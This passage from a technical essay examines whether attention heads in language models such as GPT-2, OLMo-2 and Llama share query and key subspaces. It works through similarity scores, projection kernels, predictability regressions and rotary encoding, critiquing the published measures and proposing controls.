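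smallest possible ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₆₄

The right-hand side is the nuclear norm of the product, so penalizing the squared entries of two matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

The difference matters because a nuclear-norm penalty pushes every singular value toward zero equally hard, whatever its size. Suppose a singular value σ of the product has to match a target s, and the loss is ½(s − σ)² + λσ, with penalty strength λ. The best σ is s − λ if s is larger than λ, and zero otherwise. For targets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ = 0.4, the best values are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank falls from 5 to 3. If the model learned the product as a single matrix, ordinary weight decay would divide every target value by 1.4 and the rank would stay at 5.

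Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the two penalties have matching local minima. In idealised training with continuous steps, the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pressure toward low rank begins long before training ends. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they found that the two sides of the equation above were almost equal for every head.

This penalty doesn't encourage heads to use the same directions. It sums the heads' separate nuclear norms across a layer, so rotating one head's query subspace away from the others doesn't change the total. In the four-dimensional example, the total is 4 both for heads A and C, which share both subspaces, and for heads A and D, which share neither. A penalty on the singular values of the query unfolding would distinguish the pairs, with a total of about 2.8 for A and C and 4 for A and D, but ordinary weight decay doesn't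 apply such a penalty.

It is less certain how much weight decay lowers the rank in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and measured the share of a head's singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. A weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, lowered this share noticeably compared with no decay. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) used the same measure on OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters and found nearly full rank at 0.1. Only a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key products.

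Halving each head's rank could have a large effect on a layer's spectrum. In the earlier calculation, going from 64 to 32 equally strong directions per head raised the share of the top 256 from 74% to 90%. But the average overlap between two random heads would fall from about 8% to 4%. The spectrum would therefore suggest more sharing across the layer, even though any two heads would overlap less.

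Klein and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a weight decay of 0.1, the setting on which the two studies disagree, so we can't tell how much of the fall-off in its spectra comes from weight decay. Turning weight decay off might not settle the matter. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, showed that training separate query and key matrices can minimise the nuclear norm of their product without an explicit penalty. Their proof covers a one-layer model on a classification problem, under conditions on the data and the starting weights.

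The low-rank pressure may also depend on how training explores the weights. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a theoretical model that averages over all plausible weights instead of selecting the best ones. They gave the weights a Gaussian prior, the statistical counterpart of weight decay. When token vectors have many more dimensions than the text has tokens, separate query and key matrices gave the same prior over attention patterns as a single fused matrix, so splitting the product into two factors creates no extra preference for low-rank attention.

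The scrambled baseline works whichever account is right for GPT-2, because it keeps every head's trained singular values. If the trained query spectrum is no steeper than the scrambled one, each head's low rank and chance overlap between heads are enough to explain its steepness.

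## Models of 128 million and 2.5 billion parameters: how similar whole query-key products are

Klein and colleagues gave no numbers for the head unfolding of GPT-2, but O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) reported numbers for a closely related measure in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*. They trained their text-generating models from scratch. The smaller models have 128 million parameters, token vectors of 768 numbers and 6 heads per layer. The larger ones have 2.5 billion parameters, token vectors of 2,304 numbers and 18 heads per layer. The head dimension is 128 in both sizes.

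In standard attention, the heads' query-key products were almost as different from each other as they could be. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that heads occupy "nearly all available dimensions with minimal redundancy". Such large differences rule out duplicate heads, but they are very weak evidence about whether heads share subspaces, because heads that all read exactly the same directions can have products that differ just as much.

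### Comparing two heads with small matrices

The similarity of heads i and j is the cosine similarity of their products P_i and P_j:

s_ij = ⟨P_i, P_j⟩ / (‖P_i‖ ‖P_j‖)

Here ⟨P_i, P_j⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

In the larger models, each product has 5.3 million entries, but there is no need to write them out. The inner product is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of P_i^T P_j, and moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. This gives

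⟨P_i, P_j⟩ = tr(W_K(i) W_Q(i)^T W_Q(j) W_K(j)^T) = tr([W_Q(i)^T W_Q(j)] [W_K(j)^T W_K(i)])

Each bracket is only 128 × 128. The first lists how strongly each query dimension of one head overlaps with each query dimension of the other, and the second does the same for keys. Two heads are highly similar only if the two sets of overlaps match in position and sign.

Heads A and C from the four-dimensional example overlap fully on both sides, but in different positions:

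W_Q(A)^T W_Q(C) = [[1, 0], [0, 1]],  W_K(A)^T W_K(C) = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0. Heads A and D also have a similarity of 0, but both of their overlap matrices are zero. A similarity of 0 can therefore occur when subspaces are identical or when they are perpendicular.

The measure depends only on the products, so no reparametrisation can change it. But these models also rescale each query and key to a standard size before taking the dot product. Stretching some of a head's dimensions and shrinking others then changes its scores even if the product stays the same, so heads with equal products may attend differently. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the products as a measure of what the heads can represent.

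### From a table of similarities to an effective rank

For a layer with 18 heads, the similarities form an 18 × 18 matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the head unfolding once each product is divided by its norm. The eigenvalues add up to 18, so dividing each by 18 gives the shares used to compute the effective rank. O'Neill and colleagues report this rank as a percentage of the number of heads.

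The score would be 100% if all 18 products were orthogonal and 1/18, or 5.6%, if all were identical. If two products were identical and the other 16 were orthogonal to them and to each other, the eigenvalues would be one 2, sixteen 1s and one 0, which gives an effective rank of 16.7 and a score of 92.6%.

O'Neill and colleagues also computed a centred version, which first subtracts the average of the normalised products from each of them, to remove what all heads have in common and measure the variety that remains. This can be calculated from the table alone, by subtracting the row average and column average from each entry and then adding the overall average.

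Centring also removes a dimension, because the 18 differences from the average add up to zero, so any 17 of them determine the last. With heads A and C, the uncentred score is 100%, but the differences from their average are (P_A − P_C)/2 and its negative. These span only one direction, so the centred score is 50%, the maximum for two heads. The maximum is 17/18, or 94.4%, for 18 heads and 5/6, or 83.3%, for 6 heads.

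### Standard heads score close to the maximum

The table includes low-rank key-value attention, which O'Neill and colleagues proposed. In this design, all heads share a key matrix, and each head adds its own small correction. Values work the same way.

| Design | 18 heads, uncentred | 18 heads, centred | 6 heads, uncentred | 6 heads, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% | 82.4% |
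| Low-rank key-value | 98.3% | 93.5% | 96.2% | 83.0% |
| Grouped-query | 95.4% | 91.7% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Latent | 92.7% | 91.6% | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Multi-query | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| Highest possible | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 83.3% |

The standard heads in the larger model have an effective rank above 17.5 in every layer. This is strong evidence against duplicates, since a single pair of heads with equal products would lower a layer's effective rank to 16.7 or less. By the same calculation, no two heads in a layer can have a similarity above about 0.68.

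But 18 independent random heads would score even higher, above 99.99% uncentred, because two random products typically have a similarity of only about 0.0004 in the larger model. Heads therefore score near the maximum before training, and 98.9% shows only that training hasn't made their products much more alike.

The centred score of 94.0% is as close to its limit as the 98.9% score is to its own. O'Neill and colleagues also counted how many principal components hold 90% of the centred variation, and found 16 to 17 for standard attention. If the variation were spread evenly over the 17 available dimensions, 16 components would hold 90% of it.

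Centring lowers the score of low-rank key-value attention by 13.2 points with 6 heads and by 4.8 points with 18, and nearly all of this difference comes from the number of heads. A score of 96.2% has to fall by at least 12.9 points to get under the ceiling for 6 heads, while a score of 98.3% has to fall by at least 3.9 points to get under the ceiling for 18. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on structure common to all heads, but this comparison of the two model sizes is mistaken because it ignores the ceiling.

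### Do multi-query heads compensate through their queries?

Multi-query attention is the only design in the table whose score rises with centring. O'Neill and colleagues call this a compensation effect. In their account, sharing the keys creates a strong common direction, and the heads compensate with more diverse queries than heads with separate keys have.

The rise alone is not evidence of this, because only a layer that scores below 94.4% can rise when centred, and any layer above that level must fall. Multi-query attention still has the lowest score of the five designs after centring, but its gap to standard attention shrinks from 12.7 points to 3.0, so most of its shortfall lies in one direction, the average product.

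That average has to come from the queries. With a single key matrix W_K for all heads, the average product is

(W_Q(1) W_K^T + … + W_Q(18) W_K^T) / 18 = [(W_Q(1) + … + W_Q(18)) / 18] W_K^T

Normalising the products first only changes the weights in the average. If the heads' query matrices were independent and random, they would nearly cancel in the average, and the uncentred score would be close to 100% even though the heads share keys. Sharing keys therefore creates a strong common direction only if the query matrices also resemble each other.

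The two scores together give a rough estimate of how similar the heads are to each other. If every head in a layer is equally similar to the average, the mean similarity between two multi-query heads is about 0.15 in the larger model and 0.4 in the smaller one. For standard heads, the same calculation gives about 0.03 and 0.13. In a multi-query layer, these similarities come entirely from the queries, so the queries are much less diverse than they could be.

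Multi-query heads might still compensate somewhat by having more varied queries than standard heads, whose products can also differ through their keys. Testing this would require comparing the query subspaces of the two designs. O'Neill (2026) repeated the compensation claim in a blog post also titled *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*. The scores fit better with another statement in that post, that multi-query heads tend to converge on similar attention patterns.

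### Different products can come from the same subspaces

O'Neill and colleagues motivated their design with earlier findings that heads' key and value projections occupy overlapping subspaces, but their own analysis found the heads nearly independent. Both findings can be true, because heads that share the same pair of subspaces can still have very different products.

Four heads that read only the first two coordinates of the query token and the last two of the key token can compute

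- x₁y₃ + x₂y₄ (head A)
- x₁y₄ + x₂y₃ (head C)
- x₁y₃ − x₂y₄
- x₁y₄ − x₂y₃

Every pair of heads has a similarity of 0, so the uncentred score is 100%, even though all four heads use the same query plane and the same key plane. A fifth head using these planes couldn't have a similarity of 0 with all four others, because a product that connects two query directions with two key directions has only 2 × 2 = 4 free entries.

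The 4,096 linearly independent products that fit into one pair of 64-dimensional subspaces can likewise be mutually orthogonal without any head being weak or specialised. Since 64 is 2^6, repeating the four patterns above at six levels gives 4,096 heads that each use all 64 directions equally strongly. O'Neill and colleagues use a head dimension of 128, which allows 16,384 mutually orthogonal products, and their layers have at most 18 heads.

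Heads can share subspaces and still score close to 100% without being carefully arranged. Suppose all 18 heads have the same 128-dimensional query subspace and the same 128-dimensional key subspace, but each head connects query directions to key directions at random. Two of their products would typically have a similarity of about 1/128, or 0.008, and the layer would score about 99.95% uncentred. Heads with completely separate subspaces would score 100%. The trained standard heads score 98.9%, which is below both, so we can't tell from their score which arrangement they are closer to.

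In the trained models, multi-query heads have identical key subspaces by construction and still score 86.2%. In low-rank key-value attention with rank-64 corrections, at least 64 of each head's 128 key dimensions must lie in the subspace of the common key matrix. Yet it scores only 0.6 points lower than standard attention in the larger model and slightly higher in the smaller one.

A lower score wouldn't prove that heads share subspaces, either. The estimates of 0.03 and 0.13 for standard heads could be due to each head's query matrix resembling its own key matrix. If the two matrices were equal, even heads with unrelated subspaces would have similarities of about 0.05 in the larger model and 0.15 in the smaller one. The scrambled baseline described for GPT-2 would test this explanation.

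*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives some direct evidence that trained heads use common directions in different ways. The paper splits the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one input direction and can act in any head of its layer. In one layer, a single query direction mattered for the model's output on 96.7% of tokens, and a single key direction on 99.8%. Together, these two directions directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query direction strongly reduced that attention in every head that showed it.

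The same query direction also works with a second key direction, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. The range differs between heads, with one seeming to attend to such tokens many positions back and another only to very recent ones. Heads can therefore share directions while their products differ. However, this sharing concerns a few prominent directions rather than whole subspaces, and the method makes it easy to find pieces that span several heads because each piece can act in all of them. The analysis found little sharing for values. The subspaces from which most of the layer's heads read their values were about as similar as random ones, or slightly less so.

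### Training with a common key matrix and small corrections

O'Neill and colleagues also tested sharing by building it into the model. In low-rank key-value attention, head i has the key matrix

W_K(i) = W_shared + U_i B_i^T

where W_shared is the same for all heads, U_i has r columns and B_i has size 128 × r. The correction U_i B_i^T therefore has rank at most r. Values have the same form, and each head keeps its own unrestricted query matrix.

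For each earlier token, the model stores one key of 128 numbers shared by all heads, plus r extra numbers per head, and does the same for values. With H heads, this stored data (the cache) takes up 1/H + r/128 as much space as in standard attention. A layer can read at most the same fraction of the key directions. With 18 heads and r = 55, that is 128 + 18 × 55 = 1,118 of the 2,304 directions, or about 48%.

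They trained models of four sizes on educational web pages. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Design | 128 million | 1.2 billion | 2.5 billion | 6.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.903 | 2.530 | 2.389 | 2.319 |
| Low-rank key-value | 2.893 | 2.509 | 2.376 | 2.288 |
| Grouped-query | 2.918 | 2.536 | 2.397 | 2.354 |
| Latent | 2.901 | 2.564 | 2.392 | 2.377 |
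| Multi-query | 2.929 | 2.573 | 2.408 | 2.304 |

Low-rank key-value attention had the lowest loss at every size while using 45–53% of the standard cache. By the formula above, those cache sizes correspond to ranks of 46 to 55. But the paper labels the models in the diversity analysis as rank 64, which would need 56% of the standard cache with 18 heads and 67% with 6.

Low-rank key-value attention's margins over standard attention are small, from 0.010 to 0.031. At 6.3 billion parameters, grouped-query attention with two key matrices did worse than multi-query attention with one, by 0.050, even though two matrices can do anything that one can. Chance or the difficulty of training can apparently produce gaps that large, so it is safer to say that low-rank key-value attention matched standard attention than that it beat it. Multi-query attention also did slightly better than standard attention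 at this model size, though its 32 heads shared one 128-dimensional key subspace and it used 3% of the cache.

Experiments with different ranks in the smallest model help to separate the effect of sharing from other effects.

| Rank of the corrections | Cache | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 117% | 2.877 |
| 64 | 67% | 2.888 |
| 32 | 42% | 2.896 |
| 16 | 29% | 2.905 |
| 8 | 23% | 2.908 |
| 0 (multi-query) | 17% | 2.929 |

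At rank 128, a correction can turn the common matrix into any key matrix, so the model can represent exactly the same heads as standard attention. Its loss was still lower, at 2.877 compared with 2.903 for standard attention. The improvement must therefore come from the way the new form trains, or from chance. The same advantage probably helps at lower ranks too, where it could hide some of the harm that sharing does.

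Comparing the ranks with each other is a fairer test of sharing. The loss rises with each reduction in the rank of the corrections, so the heads benefit from having their own key and value directions. But the benefit is modest, since cutting the rank from 128 to 32 raises the loss by only 0.019. As in the GPT-2 experiments, there is no control with separate, shorter heads.

Keys and values always had the same restriction, and restricting both did no visible harm. Restricting only the keys still allows every model in which both are restricted, so it shouldn't require a higher loss. Heads can therefore work with about half the usual number of key directions, many of them common to all heads. How much further the keys could shrink on their own is unknown.

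Where sharing hurt performance, we can't tell whether the keys or the values were responsible. After further training on instructions and exercises, the 2.5-billion-parameter multi-query model solved only 3.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, compared with 13.4% for standard attention. The two models had almost the same average on four tests of science questions, general knowledge and arithmetic. O'Neill reported similarly low HumanEval scores for multi-query models of 128 million parameters (2.4%) and 6.3 billion parameters (4.3%).

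Keys and values may well differ in how much compression they tolerate. *Q-First* (2026) describes them as "different kinds of objects" that sharing designs treat as one. In a trained model of width 1,024, cutting the query and key matrices to rank 48 raised the prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte, while cutting the value matrices to the same rank raised it by 4.62. Even cutting the query and key matrices only to rank 512 raised the error by 0.15 bits per byte.

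O'Neill and colleagues did not test what happens when heads share queries. Every head in all four sizes of low-rank key-value model had its own full query matrix, so the training results provide no evidence about query subspaces.

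## OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2: comparing query or key subspaces separately

Heads with very different query-key products can still read the same directions, so we also need to compare their query subspaces with each other and their key subspaces with each other. We can do this using the weights alone, or by running the model on text and testing whether one head's keys predict another's.

In GPT-2-small, subspaces overlap only slightly more than they would by chance, while in Llama 3.1 8B, a few heads predict most of the variation in another head's keys. This contrast may reflect the measures as well as the models, because predictability, unlike overlap, also depends on the token vectors that the heads receive.

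### Principal angles and the projection kernel

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two heads of dimension 64 have 64 such angles between their query subspaces and 64 between their key subspaces.

For example, the plane spanned by e1 and e2 shares e1 with the plane spanned by e1 and (e2 + e3)/√2, so the first principal angle between them is 0°, and the second is 45°.

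To compute the angles between the column spaces of two key matrices, we find 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span each space and make them the columns of U_i and U_j. The singular values of the 64 × 64 matrix U_i^T U_j are the cosines of the angles.

The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

PK = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ₆₄

For the two planes above, the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The kernel equals the subspace overlap defined earlier times the head dimension, so it ranges from 0 to 64 here, and reparametrising a head does not change it.

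Two random heads with GPT-2-small's dimensions have an expected projection kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira also derived the variance in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). For these dimensions the standard deviation is 0.11, so random pairs nearly always fall between 5.0 and 5.7.

The sum doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. A kernel of 8 could mean that two heads share eight directions exactly and have nothing else in common, or that all 64 angles are about 69°. The individual angles distinguish these cases. In the limit of large dimensions, the smallest angle between two random subspaces of these proportions is about 56°, so a much smaller angle is a sign of a shared direction even if the sum is close to chance.

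### Modest overlap in GPT-2-small

Yamagiwa and colleagues proposed the kernel as an alternative to the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced to find heads that read the output of heads in earlier layers. For two matrices M and N, the composition score is ‖MN‖/(‖M‖ ‖N‖). On the query side of heads i and j, it becomes

‖P_i^T P_j‖ / (‖P_i‖ ‖P_j‖)

Directions with large singular values count more in this score, so a few strong directions can dominate it. Its scale is also hard to interpret, since two identical heads with 64 equally strong directions score only 1/8, and two random heads of that kind score about 0.036. The kernel removes both problems by replacing each product with a projection matrix, which gives every direction the same weight. The drawback, as with any comparison of subspaces, is that weak directions count as much as strong ones.

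Most of the comparisons are between heads in different layers. The main test used 36 heads, 24 of which earlier research had linked to completing sentences with the right name. Yamagiwa and colleagues added the other 12 because those heads scored highly on tests for the same kinds of behaviour, such as attending to the previous token. When they ranked pairs of heads by how well the later head's queries, keys or values matched the earlier head's output, the kernel identified these 36 heads better than the composition score did. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.395 for the kernel and 0.265 for the composition score.

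The appendices also compare heads within a layer. The average kernel across all pairs of heads in the model was 7.65 when comparing queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs. This is an overlap of 12%, compared with 8.3% for random heads. The averages within single layers were usually higher, and for queries and keys they rose with depth.

GPT-2-small's heads' subspaces therefore overlap only a little more than they would by chance. Two heads would have a kernel of 7.65 if they shared two or three directions exactly and the rest of their subspaces overlapped at random.

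This average is more than twenty standard deviations above the random value, but that isn't a significance test. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the spread of real kernels doesn't match the random distribution even for the type of pair that comes closest to it. The scrambled baseline described earlier would be a better test.

Heads in some groups overlap with each other much more than the average pair does. GPT-2-small has six annotated induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They form 15 of the model's 10,296 pairs. Ranking all pairs by the overlap of their key subspaces identified these 15 with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.685, compared with about 0.0015 for a random ranking. Ranking by query subspaces gave 0.199. Only four of the 15 pairs are in the same layer, so this is mostly evidence that heads with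 similar functions in different layers use similar directions.

The composition score sometimes does better than the kernel. For the keys of previous-token heads, it reached 0.111, while the kernel reached only 0.010. These heads may share their strongest key directions but not their whole key subspaces.

### Overlap dimension during OLMo-2's training

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* measured sharing across a whole layer at once, using saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of training. For a layer with H heads, the overlap dimension of the keys is

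OD = rank W_K(1) + … + rank W_K(H) − rank [W_K(1), …, W_K(H)]

The overlap dimension is the number of directions the heads would read in total if they shared none, minus the number they actually read. On the key side, it is 2 for the four-dimensional heads A and C, and 0 for heads A and D. A layer of OLMo-2 7B has 32 heads of dimension 128, so its overlap dimension can range from 0 to 3,968.

After 100 training steps, the heads in each layer shared fewer than five query, key or value directions. The overlap then grew fastest for keys and more slowly for queries, and barely changed for values.

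But trained weights nearly always have the maximum exact rank, so the result depends on how small a singular value must be to count as zero, and the paper gives no threshold. In a layer of this size, the choice matters even for random heads. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 50 singular values below 1% of the largest and about five below 0.1%, while a single random head has none that small. Independent heads would therefore have an overlap dimension of about 50 at the first threshold and 5 at the second.

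Differences in scale can also make subspaces appear to overlap, just as they distorted the spectrum of concatenated matrices. Suppose we divide head D's keys by 1,000 and multiply its queries by 1,000. If we count only singular values above 1% of each matrix's largest, the keys of heads A and D still have rank 2 each, but placed side by side they have rank 2 instead of 4, so the overlap dimension rises from 0 to 2.

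The flat curve for values is somewhat reassuring. The value matrices have the same shape and went through the same training as the key matrices, so training does not cause this growth in every projection. The growth for keys could still partly reflect key matrices becoming more uneven in scale than value matrices. The projection kernel would avoid this problem, so growth in its average during training would be easier to interpret.

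### Predicting one head's keys from another's

The same paper tested how well one head's vectors can be predicted from another's by running models on 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens, and recording every head's queries, keys and values. For a target head t and a reference head r, least-squares regression finds the matrix G for which G^T k_r best predicts the target's key k_t. R² is the share of the target's variation that the prediction explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the target's average.

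The reference head could come from the target head's layer or an earlier one. The researchers tested all pairs, then combined the best individual references for each target in one regression. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean R² for keys was 0.71 with three references and 0.76 with five. With one reference, the paper reports a median of 0.57 in one passage and about 0.50 in another.

In a randomly initialised version of the model, one head explained less than 5% of another's key variation on average, close to the value expected if the inputs vary equally in all 4,096 directions. A reference head reads 128 directions, so it should explain 128/4,096, or about 3%, of an unrelated head's variation. Five unrelated heads together read 640 directions and should explain about 16%. This 16% is the baseline for the 0.76, not the figure for one head.

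The paper also proves that random heads predict each other poorly, but its theorem is much weaker than the 3% figure. It guarantees that the error is at least half its expected value, which for these dimensions rules out only an R² above about 0.52. The proof also assumes isotropic inputs, which matters much more for trained models.

### Unrelated heads can predict each other

Let Γ be the covariance matrix of a layer's input vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. For two heads in the same layer, the regression error, leaving aside any constant offset, is

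error = ‖Γ^(1/2) (W_K(r) G − W_K(t))‖²

where Γ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Γ. If the inputs are isotropic, Γ is a multiple of the identity and only the weights matter. In general, the regression can ignore any mismatch between the weights in directions where the inputs hardly vary.

Head A's key is (y₃, y₄) and head D's is (y₁, y₂), so their key subspaces are perpendicular. But if y₃ = y₁ and y₄ = y₂ for every token in the data, either head's key can be predicted perfectly from the other's.

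Input coordinates that are correlated, but not perfectly, could produce R² values like Llama's. Suppose one input direction carries 53% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 1,300 others. Independent random heads of dimension 128 would then predict each other with an R² of about 0.57 from one reference and 0.76 from five. Llama's R² values alone therefore can't rule out that its heads are unrelated. The calculation doesn't show that they are unrelated, because its inputs are invented.

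Comparing the trained model with the randomly initialised one can't rule it out either, because training changes both the heads and the vectors they read, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

Inputs can strongly shape queries and keys. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct that mainly attend to the token a fixed distance back. Before rotary encoding adds position, the queries and keys of these heads are almost rank one, so nearly all tokens share one query direction and one key direction.

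Cheng and colleagues trace this to two causes. The token embeddings lie close to a cone, so they all have a large component along its axis, and the heads' query and key matrices project them onto that axis. The weight matrices themselves can have a rank higher than one. For example, a key matrix with 128 independent columns can produce almost rank-one keys if the inputs vary little in the other directions it projects onto.

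Two such heads could do different things even if their keys are easy to convert into each other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some of these heads attend to the current or previous token and others to tokens more than 500 positions back.

This finding doesn't directly explain an R² of 0.76, because the usual R² subtracts the target's average first, which leaves no variation to predict in a key that is the same for every token. But if a regression leaves the average in, almost any head could predict a nearly constant key, so researchers need to report whether they subtracted it.

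The results for values suggest that inputs contribute to predictability. The paper reports that values also become more predictable as the number of references grows in OLMo-2, Llama and Falcon3. Yet OLMo-2's value subspaces stayed nearly perpendicular throughout training. If inputs were approximately isotropic, such heads would hardly predict each other. References from earlier layers could account for some of the observed predictability.

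The GPT-2-small results support the same conclusion for queries and keys. If each head's directions were equally strong, an average overlap of 12% would give an R² of only 0.12 for one reference on isotropic inputs. Llama 3.1 8B may have more overlap in its weights than GPT-2-small, but it would need several times as much to reach an R² of 0.5 on such inputs.

The location of each head's best predictor is harder to interpret. Early in OLMo-2's training, almost every head's best predictor was in another layer, but by 50,000 to 100,000 steps most were in the same layer. Chance would produce the early pattern, since a head halfway up the model has about sixteen times as many candidates in earlier layers as in its own. The later pattern is clearly learned, but heads in one layer receive exactly the same inputs, so concentrated inputs would favour predictors from the same layer even if the heads'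 weights were unrelated.

### Weighting by the input covariance

We can separate the two causes by putting the input covariance into the weight comparison and then changing the heads and the inputs one at a time. For a reference and a target in the same layer, R² is

R² = ‖Π Γ^(1/2) W_K(t)‖² / ‖Γ^(1/2) W_K(t)‖²

where Π projects onto the column space of Γ^(1/2) W_K(r). With isotropic inputs and equally strong target directions, this is simply the subspace overlap. With the real Γ, it gives the R² of the regression without fitting anything. Several references only require placing their key matrices side by side.

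The cosines of the principal angles between the weighted matrices are the canonical correlations between the two heads' keys, a standard measure of how closely two sets of variables are related. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe this classical link but apply the kernel to unweighted matrices. They criticise the composition score for ignoring that real token vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and the same criticism applies to the kernel.

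Four versions of the calculation are needed:

| Heads | Isotropic inputs | Real inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Overlap of the weights | Observed predictability |
| Scrambled | Chance, about 3% from one head or 16% from five in Llama | Predictability due to the inputs alone |

The projection kernel and the overlap dimension belong in the top left cell, and the regressions on Llama's keys belong in the top right. The bottom right measurement, in which a trained model's inputs are fed to heads with weights unrelated to each other, is missing. If these heads also reached 0.76 from five references, the inputs alone could explain the result. If they reached 0.3, most of the predictability would have to come from the trained weights.

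A gap between trained and scrambled heads could arise because all the trained heads favour the directions in which the inputs vary most. That would still be sharing, but it may involve only a few of each head's 128 dimensions, and the principal angles would show how many.

The same weighting works for whole products. Without rotary encoding, the weighted product of head i is

Γ_q^(1/2) P_i Γ_k^(1/2)

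Its energy is the average squared score for query and key tokens drawn independently from real text. Because of the softmax, queries and keys need slightly different matrices. The average key vector adds the same amount to all of a query token's scores, which doesn't change the attention weights, so Γ_k should be the covariance around the average. The average query vector can favour some keys over others, so Γ_q should include it. Using these weighted products in the stacked spectra described for GPT-2 would measure sharing in the directions that affect attention on real text.

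### Rebuilding half the heads

A high R² doesn't guarantee that a model can use the predicted keys, because the unexplained part may be what distinguishes the right token from the wrong one. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* tested this by storing only half the heads' keys or values in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and predicting the rest from those. The table shows the results with prediction matrices fitted on school mathematics problems. The first score column averages six mathematics tests, and the second is for HumanEval, the programming test.

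| Rebuilt heads | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.77% | 58.35% |
| Half the key heads | 34.80% | 51.82% |
| Half the value heads | 32.47% | 42.68% |
| Half of both | 30.04% | 20.12% |

Rebuilding keys lowered the average mathematics score by 1.97 points, rebuilding values lowered it by 4.30, and rebuilding both lowered it by 6.73. The model can evidently work with keys rebuilt from other heads, at least for the half that the method chose because they were easiest to predict. Losses on programming were much larger, so the mathematics average understates how much rebuilding hurts performance, especially for values.

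Shortening the keys does less harm, which fits their greater overlap in OLMo-2. It might also mean that errors in keys affect attention less than errors in values, since a small error in a score often leaves the same token with the largest weight. As in the BERT conversions, no control shortened each head separately, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from relations between heads.

Applying the prediction matrices to a different kind of text gives another clue about the role of the inputs. The same G would work on any text if the target's weights were exactly W_K(r) G, but should fail on other kinds of text if the prediction relied on correlations in one kind.

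Fitting the key matrices on psychology questions instead of mathematics lowered the mathematics average by about one point, to 33.79%. For the value matrices, the programming score was 49.39% when they were fitted on code, 42.68% when fitted on mathematics and 35.36% when fitted on psychology. The relations between key heads are therefore less specific to one subject than those between value heads. Shared key subspaces would produce this result, but so would correlations that hold across all kinds of text.

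### The missing information about pairing

Even perfect prediction on both sides would not make two heads duplicates. Suppose a reference head predicts both the queries and the keys of a target exactly, using matrices F and G:

q_t = F^T q_r,  k_t = G^T k_r

Leaving out rotary encoding, the target's score is then

q_t · k_t = q_r^T F G^T k_r

The reference head's score is q_r^T k_r. The two heads give the same scores on all such queries and keys only if F G^T acts on them like the identity matrix. Separate regressions for queries and keys can both reach an R² of 1 whatever F G^T is.

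For heads A and C, F is the identity and G swaps the two entries of the key, so both regressions fit perfectly even though the products differ. The projection kernel doesn't detect this difference either, because it takes its maximum value for this pair on both the query and key sides.

One-sided measures can therefore answer the shared subspace question by showing that heads could draw on common queries or common keys. We can test whether the heads also use them in the same way by computing F G^T from the two regressions or by comparing the heads' products, weighted by the input covariance.

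## Llama-style models: what rotary position encoding does to the product

BERT adds position vectors to its tokens before the first layer, so a single query-key product describes a head's scores at every distance. Llama and most other current open models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. With this encoding, the plain product W_Q W_K^T gives the correct score only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Two heads can have identical plain products and still attend to different tokens, so the BERT method needs changes before it can be used on these models.

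### One product for every distance

Rotary encoding divides a head's dimensions into pairs, so a head of dimension 128 has 64 planes. Each plane has its own frequency f, and a token at position m has its query and key rotated by the angle mf in that plane. Let R(m) be the matrix that performs all these rotations. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score before dividing by √d_k is

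(R(m) W_Q^T x)^T (R(n) W_K^T y) = x^T W_Q R(n − m) W_K^T y

Only the difference t = n − m matters, and it is −1 for the previous token. The head therefore has a family of products, one for each t:

P(t) = W_Q R(t) W_K^T

*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) uses the same family to extend a proof about shortening heads to rotary models.

In Llama-2-7B, the fastest plane rotates by 57° per token. Each plane after it is about 13% slower than the one before, and the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. The plain product is a fair approximation for the slow planes over short distances. Of the 64 planes, 43 rotate by less than 30° over 10 tokens, 27 over 100 tokens, and 11 over 1,000 tokens.

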